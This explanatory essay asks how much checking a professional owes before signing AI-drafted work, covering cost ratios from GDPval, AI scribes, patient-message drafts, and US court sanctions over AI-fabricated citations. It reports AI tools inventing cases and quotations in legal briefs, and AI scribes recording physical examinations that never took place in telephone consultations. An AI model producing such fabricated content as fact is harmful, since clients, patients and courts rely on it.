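# Reasonable verification when checking AI work costs nearly as much as doing it

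## What does a person promise by signing for work an AI did?

Professionals sign much of their work before anyone acts on it, as lawyers do with court filings and doctors do with clinical notes. Such a signature is an attestation, a statement by a named person that a piece of work meets a stated standard. The signer answers for the work, whoever or whatever produced it. In law, the signer usually has a duty of reasonable inquiry, which means investigating as far as the circumstances require before signing. Generative AI can draft a brief or a note in minutes, but checking the draft thoroughly can take a person almost as long as writing it. Reasonable verification concerns how much of that check the signer must still do.

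A lawyer, for example, must sign an AI-written brief today. It reads well, and it has 30 citations and a long argument on an unsettled point of law. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes *Coomer v. Lindell*, in which a federal judge in Colorado identified nearly thirty defective citations in a single brief, including invented cases and misquotations. The lawyer in the example does not know how many such defects her own brief has, if any.

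### What an attestation is for

Her signature lets people who were not there when the work was done skip checking it themselves. A judge, for example, can start from the assumption that someone qualified has already looked at the cases. The signature also identifies a person whom the court can fine and the client can sue.

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-generated course materials at a university, describes the first of these uses well. A named expert's mark gives students a reason to use the material that takes them little effort to check. It also lets them base their trust on a human check instead of on how fluent the text is, since AI text can read equally well when it is wrong.

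When the signer has not checked the work, readers who relied on the signature instead of checking for themselves are exposed to its errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in high-loss fields, cites a case in which neither the filing lawyer nor the trial court caught non-existent authorities. The court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, documented a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. The invented examination appeared in the part of the note that a clinician signs and that later readers take as observed fact.

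### Four things a signature can mean

A reader could take the lawyer's signature to mean any of these:

- I did this.
- I checked all of it.
- I followed a sound checking process.
- I will pay if it is wrong.

If she had written the brief herself, the same work would have made the first three true and the fourth unsurprising. She would have searched for each case, read it to see whether it helped, and quoted from the page in front of her. Writing and checking would have been largely the same activity, and her research habits would have been the process, so nobody would have needed to ask which of the four she meant.

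Even before AI, the person who signed a piece of work had not always done it. Partners sign briefs that associates draft, and the American Bar Association's model rules make supervising lawyers responsible for the conduct of their juniors and assistants. But the associate had read the cases, and the partner could ask about them. When an AI drafts the brief, there may be no person who has read any of the cases.

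When an AI did the work, authorship is the first thing a signature stops promising. *ClawXiv* (2026), a proposal for archiving research that people and AI systems produce together, says that where an AI wrote the substance and a human made small corrections, it is false to call the human's signature a claim of authorship, and the honest reading is approval. *Witnessd* (2026) points out that a digital signature doesn't settle who or what wrote the text either. It proves that the signer holds a key and attests to the content.

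A signer can still truthfully say "I checked all of it", but checking everything takes a lot of work. A New York model rule, which judges there may adopt, requires a similar promise. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains that a signature on an AI-assisted filing under that rule attests that a careful review took place. Florida's rule, as set out in the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), requires each signer to state that she has read the document, that to the best of her knowledge good grounds support it, that she is not filing it for delay and, since June 2026, that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The new clause is a promise about the citations themselves, so one bad citation makes it false, however many hours she spent checking. As worded, the Florida list does not cover an argument that the brief should have contained but did not.

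A signer who says only that she followed a sound process makes a weaker claim, which can be true even if the work contains an error. The value of that claim depends on whether the process catches errors. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. The policy did not specify how much verification the tool and the task required. Williams argues that nobody has yet measured the failure rates needed to determine this for legal AI.

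AI affects the promise to pay least, because that promise does not depend on how the work was done. Williams reads certification this way, as the lawyer taking personal responsibility for the filing without asserting that she was right to rely on the tool. LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court tackles AI hallucinations with new rule* (2026) notes that Florida lawyers were already certifying that they accept responsibility for what they sign before the court added the promise about citations. But someone who takes responsibility for work does not always pay for its errors. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities. One of them, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility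 for its errors. The judge sanctioned only the other two, at $3,000.

The difference matters most to the people who rely on the signature. A full check, or a process known to work, gives them grounds for not checking the work themselves, while a promise to pay gives them someone to pursue afterwards. The promise is also indirect evidence of care, since a person who stands to lose money has a reason to check, but that evidence is weak when the penalty is small compared with the effort of checking. A signature on AI work can therefore still identify who is responsible when it no longer gives others a good reason to skip their own checks.

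### What each kind of error costs to find

Whether the lawyer can honestly mean "I checked all of it" depends on what she is checking for. Suppose she would have needed twenty hours to research and write the brief herself (the hours in this example are invented).

A citation to a case that does not exist is the easiest error to find. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches common AI mistakes to what catches them, and a free lookup tool is enough to catch this one. At two minutes a citation, the lawyer can check all thirty in an hour. A real case that a later court has overturned is nearly as easy to catch for anyone who subscribes to a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated earlier ones. Citing an overturned case is a serious legal error, so how easy a mistake is to find depends more on the available tools than on how serious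 it is.

A real case that does not support the point takes longer to catch than an invented one, because somebody has to read it. At twenty minutes each, thirty cases add ten hours. These errors often appear alongside invented cases. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York case that made fake citations notorious. Checking only whether each case exists is meant to catch the ten fabrications. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a more recent case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Seven quotations in the filed brief still misrepresented the decisions or did not appear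 in them, and the judge fined him $1,000.

The last group is flawed analysis and missing arguments. The lawyer has to work out unsettled points herself to tell whether the brief's reasoning on them is sound, and look for better arguments to tell whether it has left out the best one. If that takes another eight hours, she will have spent nineteen hours checking a brief that would have taken twenty to write.

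Omissions are the worst of these because nothing in the text points to what is absent. Williams separates errors of commission, which are present in the text and which a reviewer can compare with the record, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the AI missed. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), which studies AI reviewers, makes the argument formally by comparing the set of items that belong in the work with the set that the AI supplied. A reviewer can find a wrong inclusion by judging each supplied item, but to find an omission, the reviewer must produce an item from outside the supplied set, which is authoring. Even a reviewer who judges every supplied item perfectly will not find an omission that way. This difficulty is easy to underrate when every sentence checks out, but *Flow-by-Flow* observes that a summary made up entirely of statements from its source can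 still reverse the source's meaning by what it leaves out.

Williams concludes that redoing the work is the only way to find an omission, and that reviewing the output cannot fulfill the duty "even in principle". That is probably too strong. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* itself allows that reviewers sometimes notice gaps, and that a known count or a coverage list can show that something is missing, though not what. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, which suggests that people may not share the blindness to omissions that the same paper measured in AI reviewers. An experienced reader expects certain things to be there. Hicks makes the equivalent point for law, where the remedy for a dropped argument is a lawyer who knows the client and the case. But lawyers have often come to know a case by doing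 the research that the AI now does.

The amount a checker has to search also varies. A clinical note is based on a transcript, so a checker can list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues found that AI reviewers did better when they worked that way. This still repeats a good part of the original job, but the list is finite. For a brief on an unsettled question, the checker would have to search all the relevant law, and no such list exists.

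Errors that take a lot of work to find are not rare in medicine. Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors across three published audits of AI scribes. In law, the best-known count mainly covers errors that are easy to find, such as fake cases. Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly number fell from 462 at the start of the year to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. But a missing argument leaves no fake case for a judge to discover, so the decline is little guide to how many missing arguments get through. Hicks points to recent tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly or dropped strong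 arguments from earlier filings. If the easy errors keep disappearing, a larger share of those left for the signer to find will be hard to detect.

### Terms, symbols and two questions

A few symbols make the lawyer's position easier to state.

- H is the hours it takes to do the job by hand.
- R is the hours it takes to review the AI's version.
- R/H is the checking cost ratio, the cost of checking a piece of work divided by the cost of doing it by hand.
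- w is the chance that the AI's version is acceptable.
- p is the chance that the work contains a serious error. It is no larger than 1 − w, since work can also be unacceptable for lesser reasons.
- s is the chance that a check catches an error that is there.
- L is the loss if the error gets through.

If she signs unread, the expected loss is pL. If she checks first and fixes what she finds, it is p(1 − s)L. For a given brief, R depends on how much she checks, and s depends on both the check and the type of error. Looking up the citations gives an R of 0.05, with s close to 1 for invented cases and close to 0 for missing arguments. Reading the cases as well raises R to 0.55, and the full check raises it to 0.95.

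At 0.95 the AI has saved her an hour. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that this is the usual outcome in legal practice, because each gain in efficiency brings a matching need to verify by hand, and the net value is often negligible. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the problem to grow across the economy, because the cost of automating a task keeps falling, while verifying it takes human time, which limits how far the cost of verification can fall.

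Williams lists what a lawyer can do when AI work takes a lot of effort to verify. She can decline the task, do it without AI, or split it up and give the AI only the parts she can verify. She can also verify everything, even if that means redoing the work, or verify what she can, accept the remaining risk and certify. Time pressure pushes her towards the last option, often as a spot check, in which she checks some items, chosen at random or by risk, instead of all of them. Rule 11, the federal rule on signing court papers, requires a reasonable inquiry before she signs but doesn't specify how many hours it should take.

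The other question is whether she will do the checking she owes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even against other evidence. Automation complacency is reduced watchfulness over a system that has usually been right. Restrepo and colleagues describe how a lawyer who finds the opening paragraphs accurate may relax just before the first fabrication. The extreme case is rubber-stamping, which means approving work with little or no examination. A rubber stamp and a careful review end in the same signature, but one way to tell them apart is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, and see whether reviewers find them. Software teams face the same problem with the pull request, a proposed change to a program that a reviewer approves or rejects before it joins the main code.

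## How much does checking cost compared with doing the work?

The lawyer's ratio of 0.95 came from invented hours. The best-documented measurement comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing, to turn real pieces of their work into tasks. AI models attempted the tasks, and other experts in the same occupation compared each result with a professional's version, with neither labelled.

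### Minutes to do and minutes to check

The timing analysis covers 220 of these tasks. The experts who contributed them reported how long each one takes a professional, and reviewers from the same occupation corrected the estimates, which averaged 404 minutes. Graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's version, as recorded by software. The ratio of checking time to working time, R/H, is therefore 0.27. Even as an average, this is rough, because a summary table in the same paper gives a mean of 9.49 hours for the 220 tasks, which would make the ratio about 0.19.

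Patwardhan and colleagues then ask what happens if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the job by hand if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model time + R + (1 − w)H

The professional always waits for the model and reviews its work. With probability 1 − w, the professional rejects that work and has to do the whole job anyway. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, worked 90 times faster than the experts, taking about four and a half minutes a task, and its work was good enough 39% of the time. The expected time per task is therefore 4.5 minutes for the model, 109 for the review and an average of 246 for redoing rejected work, or about 360 minutes in total. Including review and rework reduces the speed-up from 90-fold to 1.12-fold.

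| Model | w | Speed-up before review | Speed-up with one try | Speed-up with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

A speed-up below 1 means the professional would have finished sooner without the AI. In the last column, she keeps asking for new versions until one passes, and reviews each one. GPT-4o's speed-up is much worse in this case, because she would read eight versions on average before finding an acceptable one.

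All four models are old by now. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied on 84.9% of GDPval tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 67.3%. These rates seem comparable with the 39% for GPT-5. The 2025 paper defines w as the share of wins, but its figure for GPT-5 seems to include ties, since CoinGeek reported 38.8% with ties included. OpenAI published no GDPval result for the newer GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report.

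If a review still takes 109 minutes and the model is as fast as GPT-5 was, GPT-5.5's rate cuts the expected time to about 175 minutes, a speed-up of 2.3. Even a perfect model could not exceed a speed-up of 3.7 (404 minutes of work divided by 109 minutes of review) unless the review got shorter.

### The break-even rule

Model time is small enough to ignore. Using the AI then saves time only if

R + (1 − w)H < H

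which simplifies to w > R/H. The chance that the AI's version is acceptable has to exceed the checking cost ratio. The rule is the same for repeated tries, where the expected time is R/w. At GDPval's ratio of 0.27, o4-mini just clears the bar and GPT-4o falls well short of it.

Suppose a job takes 10 hours by hand and an AI's version is acceptable 85% of the time. If the review takes 2.7 hours, the 15% chance of having to redo the job adds 1.5 hours, so the expected time is 4.2 hours, less than half the time by hand. If the review takes 9 hours, the expected time is 10.5 hours, half an hour more than doing the job by hand, and even a flawless AI would save only one hour. The lawyer with the nineteen-hour check is in this second position, and would save time on average only if the AI got the brief right more than 95% of the time.

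The other half of the rule, w, varies widely between tasks. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* presents results from the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, to a standard a paying client would accept. The Decoder reports a best score of 16.1%, for Anthropic's Fable 5. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, compared with 84.9% on GDPval. At 6.3%, trying the AI first saves time only if the client can judge the result in less than a sixteenth of the time the job takes. That is plausible for a short animation but much less so for a set of building plans.

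GDPval's high scores therefore don't carry over to professional work in general. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in both tests are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI can do a whole job. Success rates also differ within one workplace. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports OpenAI's figures for research tasks that its staff hand to AI agents. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. With a ratio of 0.27, delegating the checks would be worthwhile, but the coding would fall just below break-even.

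### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes a reviewer who accepts every good version and rejects every bad one. But GDPval's own graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and physicians miss some of the errors in AI drafts. The formula also counts only hours, so it leaves out the losses from errors the reviewer misses. Anyone signing off on the work would have to add the expected loss, p(1 − s)L.

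Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. They asked more experts to rate the GPT-5 outputs that had been judged worse than a professional's, and about 3% of these were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong if used in real life. That is a little under 2% of all GPT-5 outputs. GPT-5 saves an average of 44 minutes a task, or roughly 40 hours for each catastrophic output that a reviewer has to catch. In some professions, that saving would not be worth the risk unless the reviewer caught almost every one.

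Assuming a full redo after each rejection, on the other hand, makes the AI look worse than it is. The most common verdict on GPT-5's losing versions was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the signer kept everything that was usable, w would be about 0.82 and the speed-up a little over 2. She can also repair a faulty version without starting again. But quick repairs help little when the check takes most of the time. In the example with a nine-hour review, repairing a faulty version in two hours instead of redoing the work in ten lowers the expected time only from 10.5 hours to 9.3.

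For a signer, the most important assumption is that grading the work takes about as long as vouching for it. This may overstate R slightly, since the graders were ranking two or more versions and had to look at all of them. But when I compare a grader's job with a signer's, I expect the assumption understates R by more than that.

A grader only has to decide which version is better and can stop once that is clear, while a signer has to trace the figures and open the sources. The grader can also compare the AI's version with a professional's, which makes a missing item easy to notice. A signer has no professional version, and producing one would take the 404 minutes that the AI was supposed to save. So the 0.27 ratio is a fair estimate for judging quality, but probably too low for vouching for the work.

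The formula also has two smaller omissions. It leaves out the time someone spends writing the complete instructions that GDPval gives the model, which makes using the model look faster than it is. Shorter instructions aren't a full solution, because GPT-5 did worse when it had to work out the context itself. The formula also leaves out the time to review the professional's own version, which a supervisor would often check too, and this makes doing the work without the model look faster than it is.

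### Replies to patients

Short jobs leave little time for checking. A doctor can answer a patient's message in two or three minutes, and reading an AI draft takes up part of that. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum et al., 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. For each of 919 messages, the clinician could start from a GPT-4 draft or a blank reply. The median total time was 157 seconds for replies started from blank and 153 seconds for replies that kept a meaningful part of the draft, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.69).

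In the same study, clinicians who used the draft spent less time writing (74 seconds against 88), but they took longer to begin (53 seconds against 34), which offset the saving. Their replies were longer, at 54 words against 34, so patients got more text for the same effort. In more than half of the clinicians' attempts to start from a draft, almost none of its wording ended up in the reply. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, possibly for different kinds of message, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized trial. The study also used GPT-4, which is far behind current models.

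A much larger study suggests that the problem persists in models newer than GPT-4, although it did not time anyone. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes research from July 2026 on 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI replies with what the physicians wrote, and measured workload by how much editing the AI replies needed. The AI replies were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate details and failed to ask follow-up questions. In one case, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested a change of diet, and the physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant.

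The researchers conclude that physicians may spend more time editing an AI-drafted reply than they would spend writing it. They infer this from the amount of editing and leave measuring the time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that the benefit becomes substantial only when physicians edit less than 30% of a draft, and that at 75% they might do better to start from scratch. Editing fell by 26% when the team adapted the AI to each physician's writing style, so the effort of checking relative to writing is not fixed for this kind of work.

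### The verification-value paradox

Law has the same dispute, with even fewer timings. Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, calls the verification-value paradox a hypothesis. The reasoning is that AI models have no grasp of whether a statement is true and don't show how they reached it. Lawyers must stand by the accuracy of everything they produce, so they have to verify all of it. Checking matters more as they trust AI with more, because its mistakes can then do more to harm a client. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes Yuvaraj's conclusion that people have "grossly overestimated" AI's net value to legal practice.

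Part of this follows from the break-even formula. If duty requires a lawyer to check every statement, the review time R depends on the number of statements, not on how often the AI is wrong. A better AI then reduces her rework but not her checking. In the example with a nine-hour review, raising w from 0.85 to 0.99 still leaves an expected time of 9.1 hours, compared with 10 hours for doing the work herself. The claim that verification time rises in step with efficiency is harder to support. Producing a draft faster doesn't make the cases it cites take longer to read. Higher stakes justify more checking, but they don't imply that the extra checking will exactly cancel the time saved.

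Practitioners reply that the saving depends on the task. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes verification as light work for low-stakes tasks and heavy work for core legal tasks. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a lawyer's critique, argues that firms use AI for parts of a file, and that nobody should judge it by legal research alone. Lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports. The critique says even a draft of 60% quality saves time, because editing is faster than writing from nothing. It also objects that Yuvaraj offers no time-and-motion data. That objection is fair, but the critique doesn't provide any hours either.

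A commenter on the critique replies that a lawyer can spend a long time confirming that an invented case does not exist, and that she also has to look for what the AI left out. The comparison with junior colleagues is also imperfect because an associate has read the cases.

The critique's most awkward claim about H is that many litigators have long relied on headnotes and inherited citations without reading the cases. If so, fully checking an AI brief could take longer than writing one the old way, and R/H would be above 1. But this would compare careful checking with careless writing, and the ratio is useful to a signer only when both meet the same standard.

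Williams gives another reason why lawyers find it hard to follow the advice to check lightly where the risk is low. They can't tell which tasks are low-risk unless the tool has been tested on their kind of task. Their own past experience is not always a good guide, because a model's performance can change even under the same version name.

### Will checking fall behind?

Catalini and colleagues predict that verification will fall behind, based on a model that gives every task two costs. The cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. The cost of verifying it is an expert's wage multiplied by the time until any mistakes come to light, divided by the expert's experience. More computing power lowers the cost of automating every task but doesn't directly affect the cost of verifying it, which falls only if mistakes come to light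 sooner or experts' experience grows faster than their pay.

The time it takes to learn whether work was right ranges from milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches to years for a bad investment. Catalini and colleagues include this delay in their cost of verifying because the person who vouches for the work is exposed to any undetected error throughout it. Their measure is therefore broader than R, and it can be high even for a check that takes an hour if the signer then has to wait years to learn whether she was right.

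They also expect experience to become scarcer, because people learn to check work by doing it and AI is taking over the routine tasks on which juniors used to learn. They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This finding is about jobs, so it is only indirect evidence about the future supply of competent checkers.

The result is a growing set of tasks that are cheap for AI to do but too expensive for anyone to verify. Firms still have a reason to use AI for these tasks, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. But the model is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues do not calibrate it with measured costs. The widening gap also depends heavily on their leaving computing power out of the cost of verifying. They acknowledge that better tools for observing AI could lower that cost, and AI checkers that reduce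 R would have a similar effect.

GDPval can't settle the question because it has only one set of review times, from 2025. With GPT-5, review took up about 30% of the expected time, and redoing rejected work took up most of the rest. If review times stayed the same, review would take up more than 60% of the expected time at GPT-5.5's acceptance rate.

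## What do courts and professional rules demand of a signer today?

In US federal courts, a lawyer's duty to check what she signs comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By signing a brief, she certifies, to the best of her knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that she has no improper purpose such as delay, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports her legal claims, and that her factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation. Rule 26(g) covers the documents that the parties exchange before trial.

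### What counts as a reasonable inquiry

The test is objective. A judge asks what a reasonable lawyer would have done in the signer's position, so a sincere belief that the brief was sound isn't enough. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that before 1983, courts looked for bad faith and rarely punished anyone. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the objective test even to a client who had signed a court paper, and called the signer's responsibility "personal, nondelegable".

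Until 1993, a signature also certified that the signer had read the paper. The committee that drafts the rules then dropped that certification as unnecessary, because the signer's other duties already require reading the paper. A lawyer who files an AI's brief without reading it has therefore made no inquiry.

The rule does not define "the circumstances", but the committee's 1983 note gives four examples:

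- how much time the signer had to investigate
- whether she had to rely on a client for the facts
- whether the paper took a plausible view of the law
- whether she depended on another lawyer, such as one who had passed her the case.

The committee also told judges to avoid hindsight and to ask what was reasonable to believe when the lawyer submitted the paper.

The cost of the inquiry is not among the committee's four factors, but the committee offered those only as examples, and some courts have considered cost. Jenner & Block's *Sanctions Under Rule 11* (2010), a law firm's guide to the case law, cites *Szabo Food Service v. Canteen*, a 1987 decision of the federal appeals court in Chicago. According to the guide, the court held that the rule does not require steps that are not cost-justified or are unlikely to produce results. The guide says only that the current version of the rule "may"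 include this kind of cost-benefit analysis.

The decisions that the guide groups with *Szabo* also apply poorly to AI work. They mostly concern facts that a lawyer could not easily get before suing, often because the other side held them. A lawyer checking an AI's brief already has the brief and can look up the cases it cites, though the check may take a long time.

Time pressure is a better-established excuse. The Supreme Court accepted in *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx* (1990) that an inquiry can be reasonable when a lawyer has only a few days left to sue, but unreasonable when she has months. Another court reversed sanctions against a lawyer who had less than 24 hours to investigate and prepare the papers. But the lawyer can't have caused the shortage of time herself, and an appeal court refused to excuse one who had let almost three months pass. A lawyer who sets aside one hour for checking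 because the AI drafted her brief in minutes has probably caused her own shortage.

At least one court has excused lawyers for missing law that was hard to find. In the 1988 case *Singh v. Curry*, a magistrate had decided that reasonable research would have found two appeal decisions, both less than a month old when the lawyers filed their complaint. The district court disagreed, because a reasonable search was very unlikely to have found either. Missing a relevant decision is an error of omission, the kind that a check of AI work is worst at catching. But the excuse depended on the research tools of the 1980s and would be harder to make now that courts post new opinions online.

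Courts also disagree about whether a lawyer who checked too little has broken the rule if the filing turns out to be sound. In *Garr v. United States Healthcare* (1994), lawyers copied a complaint that another firm had recently filed and put in their own clients' names. They had read a newspaper article that supported one of its 26 paragraphs of allegations, but had never reviewed the sources for the rest. The federal appeal court in Philadelphia held that they had broken Rule 11, and that a "stroke of luck" would not save them if the complaint happened to be justified. Two years later, the appeal court in San Francisco refused to allow sanctions for a well-founded complaint, however little its lawyers had investigated.

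The complaint in *Garr* is a close pre-AI equivalent of an unchecked AI-drafted brief. In the Philadelphia court's view, a lawyer who signs a paper promises to have made an inquiry. The San Francisco court takes the lawyer to promise only that the paper is acceptable, so a lawyer who signs good AI work unread does not risk sanctions there. The difference rarely matters, because judges seldom ask how a lawyer checked a brief unless they have already found something wrong with it.

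### The AI cases

The cases about AI began with *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. A passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss his lawsuit, and their brief cited decisions that did not exist. One later court counted seven of them, and Rodriguez counted nine. When the judge asked for copies, the lawyers supplied excerpts that were also fake and carried the names of real judges. The judge held that a fake opinion is not "existing law", so citing one cannot satisfy Rule 11, and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

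Rodriguez lists 50 federal cases through late 2025 that dealt with similar filings under Rule 11. Most courts found a violation. Fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500, though one lawyer also had to pay $85,567.75 of his opponents' fees and costs. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* (2025), a lawyer argued that he had trusted the AI of a well-known legal research service, and the court replied that good-faith use of even a reputable tool "is no excuse".

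Two federal appeals courts addressed this problem in early 2026. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) concerned a reply brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. The lawyer first told the court she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly. She described no steps to verify the brief's factual claims, and the court concluded that she had taken none. It fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been forthcoming.

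The same court had earlier considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. Many public commenters argued that lawyers already had a duty to check for accuracy. The court dropped the proposal, and in *Fletcher* it relied on a general appellate rule about conduct "unbecoming a member of the bar" and on its inherent power to punish abuse of the courts.

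The penalties were much heavier in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026), a dispute over a fireworks show in Tennessee. The court found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in the briefs. When it ordered the two lawyers to explain how they had checked their citations, they replied that the order was void and amounted to harassment. Each had to pay $15,000, and together they had to pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court never expressly found that AI had produced the citations. That finding wasn't necessary, because a lawyer has the same duty to check a citation wherever it came from.

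When *Fletcher* was decided, Charlotin's database listed 239 cases in which US lawyers had filed hallucinated material. Its much larger worldwide total also includes filings by people without lawyers. Whether the sanctions deter anyone is a separate question.

### Relying on a colleague

The committee's 1983 note treats dependence on another lawyer as a reason to expect less of a signer. Courts have given this little weight in the AI cases. In February 2026, a federal court in Kansas rejected the defense that a signer had relied on a colleague. In that patent case, *Lexos Media IP v. Overstock.com*, five lawyers had signed for a filing that cited authorities invented by AI.

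Jenner & Block cite a 1990 ruling that relying totally on another lawyer to evaluate the facts and prepare the complaint is itself a violation. A colleague's work can reduce what a signer has to do, but she must still do some checking herself. Courts tend to consider each lawyer's role when they set penalties. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), the lawyer who drafted the papers with fake cases was fined $3,000, and two others whose names appeared on them were fined $1,000 each.

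The main exception arises because judges usually raise fake citations without waiting for the other side to complain, and appeal courts disagree about which test then applies. Most still use the objective test, but some require conduct close to contempt of court, and the federal appeal court in New York requires bad faith. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), Michael Cohen's lawyer filed three fake cases that Cohen had sent him, believing that another lawyer had found them. The judge said the conduct showed at most "extreme carelessness" and declined to impose sanctions. Rodriguez wants the committee to make the objective test apply everywhere.

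If a signer can't rely fully on a licensed colleague, she has even less reason to rely on an AI, which has no license to lose.

### Checks that take minutes

Almost all of these errors would have been quick to find. The lawyer in *Fletcher* could have tested the 16 quotations by opening each cited case and searching for the words, which would have taken about half an hour at two minutes each. One of the worst misstatements in *Whiting* was a claim that the trial court had imposed sanctions without anyone asking for them. The city had filed a motion for sanctions, as anyone who looked at the court file could have seen.

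This is partly because of how such cases come to light. A judge who notices a nonexistent case or quotation can prove the error in a sentence. Bush calls the count in *Whiting* conservative because it leaves out sloppy citations and anything that was only arguably a misrepresentation. When a brief's reasoning is poor, a judge normally rejects the argument, and nobody asks whether the lawyer spent enough time on it.

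*Mata* contains an example of the harder kind of error. Rodriguez points out that the passenger had a real argument. His claim had missed the two-year deadline in a treaty on airline liability, but the appeal court in New York had not decided whether an airline's bankruptcy could pause that deadline. His lawyers could have argued the point from real authorities, although Rodriguez does not say they would have won. The judge punished them for the invented cases. Their failure to make the real argument properly mattered more to their client, but Rule 11 barely covers it, because the signer certifies the contentions that are in the paper.

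These courts have stated the duty more broadly than the facts of their cases required. The *Whiting* court, quoting a California decision, said that no court filing should contain a citation that the lawyer has not personally "read and verified". For the lawyer with thirty citations, reading the cases would add ten hours to a one-hour lookup. But the lawyers in *Whiting* would have failed even the one-hour lookup, so the court did not have to decide whether the other ten hours are always necessary. None of these courts had to judge a lawyer who confirmed every case and quotation but read only the passages her brief relied on.

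Rodriguez proposes a minimum for the committee to adopt as guidance. A lawyer who uses generative AI would have to take reasonable steps to confirm that:

1. every legal authority exists
2. each authority supports the point for which the brief cites it
3. someone has reviewed any AI-generated argument for "logic, clarity, and merit".

The lawyer could not delegate these obligations to another person or to a machine.

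The first two requirements are clear enough to plan around, and meeting them takes about eleven hours in the example. The third is much less definite. To review the argument's merit, a lawyer could read the brief once critically or spend eight hours working out the unsettled points herself. Rodriguez does not specify which is enough, and most of the uncertainty about a check that takes nearly as long as the work itself comes from this third requirement.

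The ban on delegation could also mean either that the signer always answers for the result or that she must do every check herself. The first reading restates what the Supreme Court said in *Business Guides*. Under the second, a partner could no longer rely on an associate to read the cases, which is stricter than the 1983 note and would add many hours to ordinary work that involves no AI.

### What the American Bar Association adds

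In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association more directly addressed how much checking is needed. It said the right degree of independent verification depends on the tool and the task. The opinion interprets the association's model ethics rules, which most states have adopted in some form, but it does not bind courts.

The opinion's most useful example is a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts. If she has read a smaller set herself and found the tool's summaries accurate, she does not necessarily have to read all the rest. She may also need to check less if the tool was built for legal work and she has had good experience with it. The opinion thus makes a real allowance for the work of checking, since reading every contract would remove most of the reason to use the tool.

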